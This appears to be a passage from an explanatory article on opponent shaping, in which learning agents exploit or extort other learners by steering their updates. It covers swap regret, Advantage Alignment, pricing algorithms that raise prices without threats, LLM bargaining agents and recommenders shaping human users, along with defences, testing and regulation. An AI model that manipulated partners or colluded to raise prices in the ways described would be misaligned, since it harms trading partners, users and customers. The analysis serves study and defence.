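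In the game below, adapted from theirs, the optimiser picks a row and the learner picks a column. Each cell gives the optimiser's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the optimiser commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2 points a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most zero on average when the learner plays Right, and exactly zero when the learner plays Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

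The optimiser can earn more by changing its play halfway through. Suppose the game lasts 200 rounds, and the learner always picks the column that would have earned it the most so far, starting with Left. The optimiser plays Top for 100 rounds and then Bottom for 100. The table shows what each column would have earned the learner by each point in the game.

| Point in the game | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next choice |
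|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 rounds of Top | 10 | −100 | 0 | Left |
| After 10 rounds of Bottom | 0 | −90 | 0 | Right |
| After 100 rounds of Bottom | −90 | 0 | 0 | (end of game) |

The learner plays Right for the last 90 rounds. The optimiser earns 2 points in each of them and averages 0.9 per round over the whole game. Middle is the learner's best reply throughout the second half, but Middle's total takes until the end of the game to recover from the first half.

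The learner finishes with zero points, the same as it would have earned by playing Middle or Right throughout, so it has no regret. But it would have earned 90 more points by playing Middle in the 90 rounds when it played Right, so its swap regret is 90.

Always picking the leading column is a simplification. An opponent who knows this rule can make the current leader do badly every time, so real no-regret algorithms add randomness. Deng and colleagues prove their result for a large class of these, called mean-based algorithms, which rarely play an action whose total is far behind the best. Exponential weights is one example. As the game gets longer and the 0.1 in the table gets smaller, the optimiser's average approaches 1.

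The same weakness appears in markets. Hartline describes an earlier result by Braverman and colleagues about a seller who deals repeatedly with a buyer that uses a mean-based algorithm. The seller can design its auctions to take the buyer's entire gain from trade.

### What low swap regret guarantees

Against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimiser can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. Deng and colleagues prove this by grouping the rounds according to the learner's action. If the learner has almost no swap regret, its action in each group is close to the best reply to the optimiser's mixture of moves in those rounds. The optimiser therefore earns about as much in each group as it would by committing to that mixture, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value.

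Hartline explains a standard way to build such a learner, which is to run one copy of a no-regret algorithm for each action. Each copy weights each round by the chance that the learner played that copy's action. In the game above, the copy for Right would have almost no record from the first half. Soon after the learner switched to Right, Middle would have the better score in that copy's record, and the optimiser would start losing 2 points a round.

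An ordinary no-regret algorithm gives the same protection in matching pennies and any other game where the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. It also works when the learner has only two actions. The only possible swaps are then to always play one action, always play the other, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so if neither of those would have helped, exchanging them wouldn't have helped either.

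Low swap regret is also necessary for protection across all games. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, show that if an algorithm can incur a total swap regret of *R*, there is a game in which an optimiser earns at least *R*/2 more than its Stackelberg value over all the rounds. They construct this game for the proof, and it gives the optimiser 1,024 actions if the learner has ten. A learner with high swap regret may therefore still be safe in the games it actually plays.

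The protection can take a long time to become useful. In one of Hartline's examples, the Stackelberg value is zero, and the learner gains at most 0.01 per round by choosing correctly. Even if the learner's average swap regret is only 0.005, the optimiser can still earn up to 0.5 per round. The optimiser's gain disappears only as the learner's regret becomes small compared with 0.01.

A learner must meet stronger conditions to resist exploitation when it has private information, such as how much it values an item for sale. Mansour and colleagues give an example where an optimiser can beat its Stackelberg value even when the learner runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each possible valuation. They define a stricter measure, polytope swap regret, and keeping it low limits the optimiser to that value. Their general algorithm for doing this has to consider every way of assigning an action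 to each valuation, which means ten billion assignments for ten actions and ten valuations.

These results are about one optimiser and one learner. With several learners, the optimiser may not be able to secure even its Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example where two learners settle into a pattern that suits them both and leaves the optimiser with less than that value. The optimiser can still guarantee a lower benchmark, which takes into account that the learners may coordinate with each other.

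### The guarantee in the prisoner's dilemma

A no-regret algorithm's behavior in the prisoner's dilemma depends on what counts as an action. If each action is a single move, the algorithm learns to defect, because whatever the other player does in a round, cooperating earns the learner one point less than defecting. Two players who cooperate for 1,000 rounds therefore each have a regret of 1,000, even though they score much higher than two players who defect. Regret is calculated as if the partner's moves were fixed, so it leaves out the retaliation that defecting would cause.

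A learner of this kind is safe, because it averages close to −2 or better in a long game. It doesn't need to see what the other action would have earned. Hartline describes algorithms that try every action with at least a small probability and give more weight to the results of rarely tried ones. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, his bounds guarantee an average regret below 0.1 after about 8,600 rounds, compared with 2,500 for a learner that sees both payoffs. The drawback is that a safe learner also defects against partners who would have returned its cooperation, and gets about −2 where it could have had −1.

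The alternative is to treat a whole policy as one action and an episode as one round. The learner can then discover that it does better by cooperating with a partner that reciprocates. But in this version of the game, the Stackelberg value is −0.5, which extortion approaches. A no-swap-regret learner prevents a shaper from averaging more than −0.5 in the long run, and the shaper can't push the learner's payoff much below −2, but it can still extort the learner within those limits. A learner that reliably finds its best reply is a better target for greedy extortion than a slow one, because it will cooperate for a very small gain.

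The guarantee also requires far more experience than a typical trial provides. Suppose a policy consists of five probabilities, each with ten possible values, so the learner chooses among 100,000 policies. By Hartline's bounds, exponential weights needs about 41,000 episodes to guarantee an average regret of 0.1 per round. The standard no-swap-regret algorithm needs 100,000 times as many, or about four billion, because its bound grows much faster with the number of actions. These are worst-case figures, and the learner might do well much sooner. But M-FOS's trials in the prisoner's dilemma lasted 100 episodes, and the bounds guarantee almost nothing over so few.

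A learner can get around part of this problem by making its own commitment. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025), the learner chooses its algorithm first, knowing only how likely each type of optimiser is. The optimiser knows the algorithm and plays the sequence of moves that earns it the most. The best no-regret algorithm in this setting effectively offers each type an outcome, and switches to no-swap-regret play if the optimiser deviates.

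In the prisoner's dilemma with single moves, no-regret algorithms can only learn to defect. An algorithm without the no-regret restriction could cooperate until its partner defects and then defect forever, which makes cooperating the partner's best plan. The learner loses its no-regret guarantee but gains a good chance of cooperation. However, finding the best unrestricted algorithm is much harder. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a method whose running time grows exponentially when both the game and the number of possible opponents are large, and they prove that an important step is computationally hard.

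The partner must also be able to discover the commitment. A meta-trained shaper could discover it by trial and error if it had practised on learners with the same rule. One that had practised only on naive learners might try its usual betrayal and set off permanent defection, which would hurt both sides.

### Does learning awareness help?

A learning-aware agent takes into account that its co-player is learning. LOLA does this, but M-FOS still exploited it. M-FOS also exploited M-MAML, even though M-MAML started close to tit-for-tat.

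Advantage Alignment has done better in tests, but they were tests of a different kind. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, assume that the other agent tries to maximise its own reward and chooses an action more often the more reward it expects from it. From this they derive a replacement for the advantage that an ordinary policy-gradient method uses:

adjusted advantage = *A* + *c* × *S* × *B*

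Here *A* is how much better than usual the current action is for the agent, and *B* is how much better it is for the other agent. *S* is a sum of the agent's past advantages, with recent ones weighted more heavily, and *c* is a positive constant. Training makes actions with a positive adjusted advantage more likely.

For example, suppose a generous action has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for the other agent, and *c* is 0.5. If the agent has recently done well and *S* is 2, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the agent becomes more generous. If it has recently done badly and *S* is −2, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so it becomes less generous. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also prove that LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two agents' advantages.

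They tested the trained agents against other policies in three larger games:

- In the Coin Game, agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and with a player that always cooperates, and a player that always defects did not exploit them.
- In a negotiation over items that each side values differently, they began by making greedy claims and moved towards cooperation with each other. Agents trained with PPO to maximise the sum of both players' rewards also did well together, but they kept cooperating when a selfish PPO agent took advantage of them.
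- In Commons Harvest, where apples stop growing back if the players pick too many, five copies shared an orchard with two exploiters. The copies scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and a reference agent trained to exploit gets 1. No other method scored above 0.94. Duque and colleagues picked the best of ten training runs for this test.

The opponents in the Coin Game included M-FOS, a meta-trained shaper. But the researchers tested each method's finished policy, so the Advantage Alignment agent was no longer learning and M-FOS had no weight updates to shape. The result therefore doesn't show whether an agent could resist M-FOS while training with Advantage Alignment. There is some reason to doubt that it could, because a shaper that accepts a bad episode now for better ones later doesn't fit the method's assumptions about its partner very well.

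In a harder test with language models, Piche and colleagues trained a new model directly against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. A selfish partner training against a fixed policy can eventually find any weakness in it, if the training searches widely enough. The new model learned to cooperate, which is good evidence that the frozen agent had no easily found weakness. It is weaker evidence about hard-to-find weaknesses, because the new model learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. Piche and colleagues describe greedy opponents and naive learners like this one, but no meta-trained shapers.

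Both sets of results support a simple defence of learning a policy that reciprocates and then freezing it. Even tit-for-tat would work in the prisoner's dilemma, because a shaper can't average more than −1 against it in a long game. But freezing stops the agent from adjusting to new games or correcting its mistakes. If the agent has a memory, it can also still adapt within an episode, and Weis and colleagues found that a second agent could learn to extort a frozen agent through this adaptation.

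Advantage Alignment has another drawback during training, because its extra term requires an estimate of how each action affects the other agent's reward. Piche and colleagues had this information because they controlled both sides, and Duque and colleagues made the players' valuations public in the negotiation game so that their method wouldn't have an unfair edge over PPO. An agent that kept learning among unfamiliar agents would have to guess their rewards, although the finished policy doesn't need them.

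### Practice with varied partners

Training against many kinds of partner should make an agent harder to surprise. Piche and colleagues paired their agents with a random mixture of the current model and its earlier versions, because an agent that plays only its latest self can forget how to handle older strategies. Meulemans and colleagues used a more varied population that included both naive learners and shapers, and the shapers ended up cooperating with each other.

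Neither experiment tests resistance directly. A direct test would take an agent from a mixed population, let it keep learning, and train a new shaper against it. Khan and colleagues found that shapers of different designs did much worse together than copies of the same design. This suggests that familiarity matters, so practice with one kind of shaper may not carry over to another.

The method also requires a lot of computation, and it may produce new exploiters, because agents that practise on naive learners can learn to extort them.

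### Refusing an unfair share

A player that won't give in to extortion removes the extortioner's profit but also lowers its own payoff. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found that people often do this in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*. In their experiment, 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing it was a program. Half faced an extortionate strategy, and half faced a generous one that wasn't designed to earn more than its partner. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents a round, and mutual defection paid 10.

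A student would have earned the most against each of these strategies by always cooperating. Students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs but in only 34.2% with the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those who faced an extortionate program never cooperated.

The harsher of the two extortionate programs gained three cents over mutual defection for every cent its partner gained. If a student had always cooperated, the program would have earned about 37 cents a round and the student about 19. Instead, the program earned 19 cents and the students about 13. Refusing to always cooperate cost the students 6 cents a round and the program 18. The extortionate programs still earned more than their partners, but less than the generous programs, and much less than the 30 cents from mutual cooperation.

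Slow learning alone doesn't explain the refusals, because the generous strategies were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. Hilbe and colleagues think many students wanted a fair outcome, and more than half said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Students also cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program cooperated, compared with 22.0% after it defected, so a habit of copying the program's last move may have been enough to protect many of them.

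A learning agent could do the same and lose less reward by refusing only part of the time. With the payoffs used for M-FOS, an extortioner with a factor of 3 gets −0.71 from a learner that always cooperates. If the learner cooperates in slightly fewer than seven rounds out of nine, the extortioner gets just under −1, so the extortioner would do better by cooperating fairly, as long as the learner then cooperated fully in return. The learner's score falls only from −1.57 to about −1.67. But the learner has to notice how often the extortioner returns its cooperation, and keep refusing even though each refusal lowers its reward, a habit that ordinary training would gradually remove.

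Refusing to cooperate with an extortioner changes its behaviour only if it can learn from the refusal and is trying to raise its own total payoff. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment in which some players could earn a €10 bonus for outdoing their partner. Their partners often defected in protest and lost money by doing so, but the extortionate players didn't become more cooperative. Without the bonus, the extortionate players would have earned less than generous players. A shaper rewarded for beating its partner, instead of for its own score, would probably be just as hard to discipline.

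Extortion is also harder to resist when the extortioner can easily find another partner, because a threat to stop cooperating then has little force. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group could replace a partner. Players with this power who used extortion earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't, and their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people succeeded at extortion only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts only made cooperation break down.

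### Limiting one partner's influence

The remaining defence is to limit how much experience with one partner can change the learner's policy, most simply by taking smaller steps. Hartline notes that a low learning rate makes exponential weights more stable against hostile data but slower to learn which actions are good. For the one-number learner, smaller steps reduce the possible loss in matching pennies but give a shaper more time to exploit an outdated habit in the prisoner's dilemma.

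Capping the size of each update doesn't prevent exploitation, because a shaper that interacts with the learner for long enough can still move it a long way in small steps. The learners that lost to Khan and colleagues' Shaper and to the language-model shapers all used PPO, which already has such a cap.

Starting out wary has a similar weakness. In experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues, a wary starting policy seemed to delay exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't prevent it. In matching pennies, the learner's starting policy made no noticeable difference.

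A learner with many partners could instead combine their data, so that each partner has little influence. Suppose the one-number learner uses the same policy with ten partners and averages their data equally. If one partner plays tit-for-tat and nine always defect, the average slope of the learner's reward is −0.8, so it learns to defect. This prevents a lone partner from luring the learner into cooperating, but it also prevents an honest one from teaching it to cooperate. The learner would learn to cooperate only if more than half of its partners reciprocated.

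Combining data also lets a partner exploit the learner without shaping it. If nine partners play tit-for-tat and one always defects, the average slope is 0.8, and the learner cooperates with all ten. In every round, the defector gets 0 and the learner gets −3 from playing with it. This can continue indefinitely because the other nine partners keep cooperation worthwhile on average.

A separate policy for each partner would remove that vulnerability. With a learning rate of 0.1, the learner would stop cooperating with the defector after ten episodes. But each policy would depend entirely on one partner's behaviour, and a shaper could again alternate between rewarding and exploiting the learner's cooperation. The learner would also have less data for each policy, so it would take longer to learn how to deal with each partner.

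## What does this mean for learning agents in real use?

The shapers in these experiments worked under favourable conditions that a real agent would seldom find all together. Five of them matter most for judging the risk outside the laboratory:

- The two agents met repeatedly, often for 100 episodes or more in a single trial.
- The partner changed its behaviour in response to the shaper's.
- The shaper could observe how its partner was changing.
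- The shaper had practised on many learners of the same kind.
- Most or all of the data behind each of the partner's updates came from playing the shaper.

Some results needed fewer conditions. The Good Shepherd does well in the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed policy, so it doesn't have to track its partner's progress after training. But no experiment described so far tested a shaper that supplied only a few per cent of its partner's data.

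### The shaper's share of the data

A learner with many partners often combines the data from all of them in one update. If a fraction *f* of the data comes from the shaper, then

update = (1 − *f*) × others' gradient + *f* × shaper's gradient

Suppose the one-number learner starts at one half, with a learning rate of 0.1. The shaper plays tit-for-tat, so the learner's reward has a slope of 1 in games with the shaper. If the other partners always defect, the slope in games with them is −1, and the combined slope is 2*f* − 1.

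When *f* is 1, the learner cooperates fully after five updates. When *f* is 0.01, the slope is −0.98, and the learner defects fully after six updates, one more than it would take without the shaper. To reverse the learner's direction, the shaper's games would need a slope more than 99 times as steep as everyone else's, but no partner in this game can produce a slope above 1.

A shaper that supplies a small share of the learner's data has more influence when the other partners' data don't affect the behaviour in question. For example, the learner might have a separate parameter for a situation that only the shaper creates, so the other partners' data contribute zero gradient to that parameter.

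| Shaper's share of the data | Other partners always defect | Other partners' data have no bearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full cooperation after 5 updates | Full cooperation after 5 updates |
| 0.01 | Full defection after 6 updates | Full cooperation after 500 updates |

In the last case, teaching the learner to cooperate takes a hundred times as long. But once the shaper starts to defect, the learner's probability of cooperating also takes 500 updates to fall to one half, the point where defecting no longer gives the shaper a higher payoff than mutual cooperation. Diluting the data therefore slows the whole cycle but does not much reduce the shaper's payoff per round.

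A shaper's influence depends on its share of the learner's data about a particular situation. For example, a seller may account for a tiny part of the sales on a large marketplace and still be a learning agent's only rival for one model of camera lens. A single operator could also increase its share by running many accounts. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so data from other partners might undo what the shaper taught or spread it to other situations.

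Dilution also makes it harder for the shaper to tell what is driving the learner's updates. Khan and colleagues' Shaper could combine information from all the games its partner was learning from, but a real trader can't see its rivals' dealings with the same partner.

### Which systems meet the conditions?

Khan and colleagues open with examples of software that continuously learns and interacts, such as personal assistants, chatbots, self-driving cars and recommendation systems. These systems learn in different ways, and some barely change between releases. The table gives a rough assessment of four kinds.

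| System | Contact with a would-be shaper | How it adapts | Can the shaper see the effects? | Can it practise first? | Shaper's likely share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing and bidding algorithms | Daily or more often | Often by continual updates | Prices are visible, rivals' bids often aren't | Yes, if the algorithm is on sale | Large in a market with few rivals |
| Recommenders | Constant | Regular retraining on users' behaviour | Partly, from what it recommends | With difficulty | Tiny overall, larger in a niche |
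| Language-model agents with memory | Only if the same parties meet again | Through notes and earlier messages | Yes, in their replies | Yes, with access to the same model | Large within one conversation |
| Models retrained on interaction logs | Frequent, but each update takes months | In the next version's weights | Only after a release | With difficulty | Tiny in most cases |

Pricing and bidding algorithms are the closest real-world match. Hartline writes that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads use algorithms, and that many such marketplaces offer algorithms to their participants as products. A rival that can buy the same product can practise against its own copy. What it learns might carry over to every seller that uses the product with similar settings.

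Most deployed language models keep the same weights until the developer releases a new version. An agent built on one can still save notes about a partner and read them before the next deal. Adapting this way makes it vulnerable to the in-context extortion that Weis and colleagues found in small networks. It also removes one of the main obstacles to training a shaper, because anyone with access to the model can reset it by opening a new conversation. A shaper with the same model and a good guess at the agent's instructions could practise thousands of times before meeting the real agent.

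Shaping an agent through retraining on logs is much slower. If a developer released a new version every three months, a trial of 100 updates would last 25 years. The developer may also filter the logs and change the training method between versions, so the shaper's experience with one version might not apply to the next. A company that trained continuously on live feedback would lose much of this protection.

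A learner can also be easy to exploit without meeting these conditions. A frozen agent that always accepts the first offer will lose money to anyone who notices. Lopsided deals between real agents therefore aren't enough to show that one side changed how the other bargains, which has to be checked separately.

### Pricing algorithms and the buyers who pay

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players are worse off when both defect. But when two shops defect by undercutting each other, their customers benefit. Shaping that leads sellers to cooperate can therefore harm customers even if no seller loses.

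Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, studied this in a market with two sellers. One seller sets its prices with a no-regret algorithm, and the other then looks for the most profitable way to price against it. The second seller can bring about high prices by drawing its price at random from a fixed distribution, without reacting to its rival.

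For example, suppose the goods cost nothing to make, a buyer will pay up to $100, and the cheaper seller always gets the sale. The second seller charges $100 in 51% of rounds and $50 in the rest. If the learner charges $49, it sells in every round and earns $49 each time. If it charges $99, it sells only when the second seller charges $100, but it earns about $50.50 a round on average. The learner therefore settles on $99. The second seller then earns about $24.50 a round on average, and the buyer pays about $75, whereas ordinary competition would have driven the price close to zero.

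The second seller can earn more by spreading its prices over a wider range. With its most profitable price distribution, each seller earns about $37 and the buyer pays about $74. This matches a figure from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who proved that prices stay within a constant factor of the monopoly price. The factors they could prove were much smaller, but they gave numerical evidence that the factor is at least 2/e, or about 0.74.

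The second seller chooses its prices for their effect on what the learner learns, so this is a form of shaping, similar to The Good Shepherd's fixed policy. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe it as implicit cooperation. It isn't exploitation in the sense used here, because the second seller earns less than the $50 each seller would earn if both charged $100. The learner does well and has little reason to change its algorithm, while the buyer pays a higher price.

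Low swap regret doesn't prevent this, because it protects the learner, not third parties such as the buyer. If the first seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, the second can draw prices from some fixed distribution that forms a Nash equilibrium with it, so neither seller can gain by switching algorithms. But if both sellers use the mean-based algorithms from the previous section, prices in this simple market fall to the competitive level. The buyer benefits because the two naive learners fail to cooperate, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

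High prices are harder to sustain when some sellers don't take part in keeping them high. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models markets in which AI agents keep prices high and a person, represented as a no-regret learner, then takes over one seller's pricing. If that seller had been earning no more than the median profit, the average price falls to at most (1 + ln *N*)/*N* of the maximum, where *N* is the number of sellers. That is 33% with ten sellers and less than 6% with a hundred. If people take over pricing for five sellers, the limit is about 9% however many sellers there are.

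The result depends on the agents not noticing the switch. When Collina and colleagues let the agents adapt to it, prices could stay high in a market of any size. An agent trained to respond to changes in how its rivals learn, as Shaper was, would be better placed to adapt than one with a fixed plan.

All of this is theory. Collina and colleagues cite several studies that link pricing algorithms to higher prices in real markets. In some laboratory experiments they cite, prices also rose as more sellers used AI agents, but in another, markets that mixed humans and AI agents could have lower prices than all-human ones because the sellers struggled to coordinate. Higher prices alone don't show that one algorithm shaped another. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues review other explanations, including threats of retaliation, algorithms that explore too little, and identical algorithms that always change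 their prices together and so never discover the benefit of undercutting.

### Agents that bargain with agents

The best field evidence on agents trading with agents comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For a week in December 2025, agents built on the company's Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents advertised goods, haggled over prices and closed 186 deals in an office chat system, all without asking the employees. The deals were worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

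Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of them, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus agents each completed about two more deals than Haiku agents. For the same item, they earned $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, when the median price in the market was $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

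The employees hardly noticed the difference, rating the fairness of deals by the two models at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got from Haiku. This matters for shaping because an owner who doesn't notice a loss won't replace the agent or step in. But the sample was small, and all the participants were volunteers who worked for the company that built the agents.

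The price gaps are evidence of unequal bargaining skill. Anthropic doesn't describe training the agents on the results of earlier deals, and the comparisons don't show Haiku agents conceding more after repeated dealings with Opus, which would have been a sign of shaping.

Simulated markets lead to the same conclusion. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products such as cars and electronics. Stronger models got better deals, and the choice of seller affected the discount more than the choice of buyer. With GPT-3.5, the weakest buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers, but with GPT-3.5 as the seller, it varied by only 2.6 points across buyers. Some buyers also went over their budgets, and some sellers accepted less than the goods had cost them.

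Each negotiation in Zhu and colleagues' experiment covered a single product and lasted at most 30 rounds. Within a negotiation, a seller could learn a buyer's weak points and the buyer could respond to what it had read, but neither side's weights changed. The models are also more than a year old, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current systems.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) is useful mainly for its method, which compares language-model agents in a simulated supply chain with the equilibrium of the same bargaining game. The comparison separates the value an agent creates from the value it gives to the other side and the value it destroys by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than none. The paper also points out that automation lets firms negotiate with suppliers that would not be worth a person's time, so the same mistake can recur across many contracts. An agent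 trying to shape others could find or create a weakness in one negotiation and use it in all the others, which would have the same effect as repeated contact.

### People as the learners

People also learn from experience, and a company can observe many of them. The trust experiment by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan shows how a shaper can prepare to influence people. Training it directly on people would have taken too many rounds, so the researchers recorded people playing simple games, trained a neural network to imitate how they learned, and had the shaper practise on that network.

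The shaper's methods were sometimes hard to spot. In a game where people chose between two buttons, its goal was to get them to favour one, but it had to make rewards available on both. It learned to put rewards on the other button when the person was unlikely to press it. Someone who saw only the total number of rewards on each button would have found nothing unfair.

These were short laboratory games with small stakes, and the shaper controlled every reward its human partner received. Outside the laboratory, people also learn from friends, work and other companies, so any one shaper controls a smaller share of the rewards they learn from. That share could still be large for a narrow behaviour, such as how someone responds to an app's notifications.

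A recommender meets several of the conditions for shaping. It interacts with its users daily and could practise on records of how millions of earlier users changed over time. Whether it becomes a shaper depends partly on its objective. A recommender trained only to get the next click isn't rewarded for giving up a click today to get more later. One trained on total use over several months has the same kind of objective as a meta-trained shaper. This objective could also benefit users, for example by leading a language-learning app to help them form a habit of practising.

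People have some defence against extortion because they are willing to punish an extortioner even when doing so hurts them too. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that none of the artificial agents trained with M-FOS did this, except perhaps when M-FOS played itself. But people can't punish exploitation they don't notice, and the employees in Anthropic's market mostly didn't notice when they got worse deals.

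A shaper trained to benefit people can leave them better off, as in the experiment by Balaguer and colleagues, but customers usually don't know what objective a company has chosen for its shaper.

### A security threat or a route to cooperation?

Security researchers tend to treat shaping as a form of attack. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) class it under exploitation, where agents use advantages in computing power, data or trust to make others do burdensome work without fair compensation. They recommend tamper-evident records of what each agent contributes, limits on agents that behave suspiciously, and penalties for coercion. They cite *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's catalogue of risks, as an early overview of the wider field.

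Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say they want to describe threats that systems of interacting agents make possible before those threats are widely observed. That seems reasonable while designs are still easy to change, but it means that shaping being on their list isn't evidence that it happens in practice.

Their case study of M-FOS also gets one result wrong. They describe M-FOS as guiding a naive learner in the Coin Game towards socially optimal cooperation, but in Lu and colleagues' experiment the learner scored far below zero while M-FOS scored far above it. The error makes shaping look more benign than it was, so correcting it strengthens their argument.

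Khan and colleagues are more hopeful in their ethics statement. They acknowledge that people could use shaping for good or bad, but emphasise that in their grid games it usually led to more prosocial outcomes than naive learning did. Their results in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma support this hopeful view, but those in the ordinary version do not. They use self-driving cars that keep learning on the road as an example of why researchers should understand these interactions before deployment.

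The Cooperative AI Foundation's article on M-FOS, which discusses work by the same research group, calls naive learning and LOLA unsafe for real-world deployment because M-FOS can exploit them. It recommends disclosing such weaknesses early so that others can fix them, as security researchers do with software flaws. An agent that detects extortion could punish the extortioner, refuse to deal with it, or report it to a trusted enforcement body.

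The article also suggests that wider use of M-FOS might be a defence, because two M-FOS agents cooperate. This seems less convincing now than it did in 2022, given that Khan and colleagues' shapers often did badly when paired with shapers of a different design. Companies are unlikely to all adopt one design and train it together. According to the article, the rising cost of defence by better shaping could also leave poorer people more exposed.

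Much of the disagreement is about which partners a shaper will meet. Those who stress cooperation are mostly thinking of shapers that meet other shapers, or of games in which both sides need each other, while those who stress security are thinking of a well-resourced shaper that meets a simple learner. The second case seems more common in the markets described here, because companies and customers already use agents of very different quality. The pricing results complicate both views, since cooperation between two agents can itself be harmful.

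### What to test before deployment

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Testing a learning agent only at release is also not enough, because a shaper acts on later updates. A useful test would run the whole learning process with the same memory and update rules the agent will have in real use.

The testers would train a selfish shaper against fresh copies of the agent and then run complete trials with new copies. They would record both sides' total rewards, including those from the early period, when the shaper may be giving up reward. They would then compare the agent's total with what it could have secured alone, to see whether learning had left it worse off than a simple safe policy. In a market, they would also need to record what customers paid.

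Testers could separate shaping from unequal skill by repeating each trial with the agent's learning switched off. An agent that loses just as much when frozen probably has an existing weakness or bargains badly. A larger loss while it is learning suggests shaping. Khan and colleagues' learners showed this pattern, losing more to Shaper when they kept learning than when they stopped after two updates. For an agent with memory, the test would also need to clear its notes between meetings.

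The testers should also vary the conditions given at the start of this section. They could reduce the shaper's share of the data from 100% to 10% and then 1%, both in situations that other partners also create and in those that only the shaper creates. They could hide some of the agent's responses from the shaper, or let it practise only on a similar agent from another developer. Limiting each partner to 5% of the data for any situation would give a platform some protection if the loss disappears at a 10% share, but little if the loss persists at 1%.

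A test like this can prove that an agent is exploitable but not that it is safe, because another method might find a better shaper. The loss to the best shaper found in testing is only a lower bound on how much the agent could lose. Computation is also a serious limit, since training a shaper can take days even for a small grid game. Training one against fresh copies of a large language model that learned through weight updates would take far more computation, so testers would probably have to use smaller models and hope that the results carried over.

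A regulator could instead look for signs of shaping in records of past behaviour. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes auditing sellers for calibrated regret, another name for swap regret. In the earlier example, the seller that drew its prices at random earned about $24.50 a round. The learner was charging $99, so the other seller could have made every sale by charging $98. Its regret is therefore more than $73 a round, while the learner has almost none. An audit would single out the manipulating seller, although both charged high prices.

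The same audit would be a poor test in other settings. An honest player who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma also has high regret. The audit can identify agents that give up immediate profit to influence their partners later, but it can't distinguish those that teach from those that exploit. It suits markets because competition law is meant to make sellers undercut each other whenever they can.

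### What the law covers

Existing competition law may not cover this kind of pricing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that courts have read the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, as requiring an express agreement between sellers. In their example, the two sellers don't communicate, and neither threatens the other. The researchers warn that a ban on algorithms that make threats wouldn't cover this pricing either.

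The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing agents that keep learning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. If such a system continues to learn after release, the developer must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. The article also requires measures against attacks by unauthorised third parties, including data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the data a system learns from.

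Neither requirement clearly covers a shaper. Shaping involves a loop between the learner's outputs and its later inputs, but the outputs need not be biased in the usual sense. It is also hard to call a shaper's behaviour poisoning if the shaper is an authorised customer or trading partner that makes genuine offers and pays what it owes. The article doesn't mention such partners, though regulators could interpret "robust" to include resistance to them.

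The article covers high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment and credit scoring, but not ordinary retail pricing or shopping agents. The Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques protects people, so it doesn't cover one software agent's loss to another unless a person suffers significant harm as a result.

These duties are not yet in force. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed them. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed high-risk areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules.
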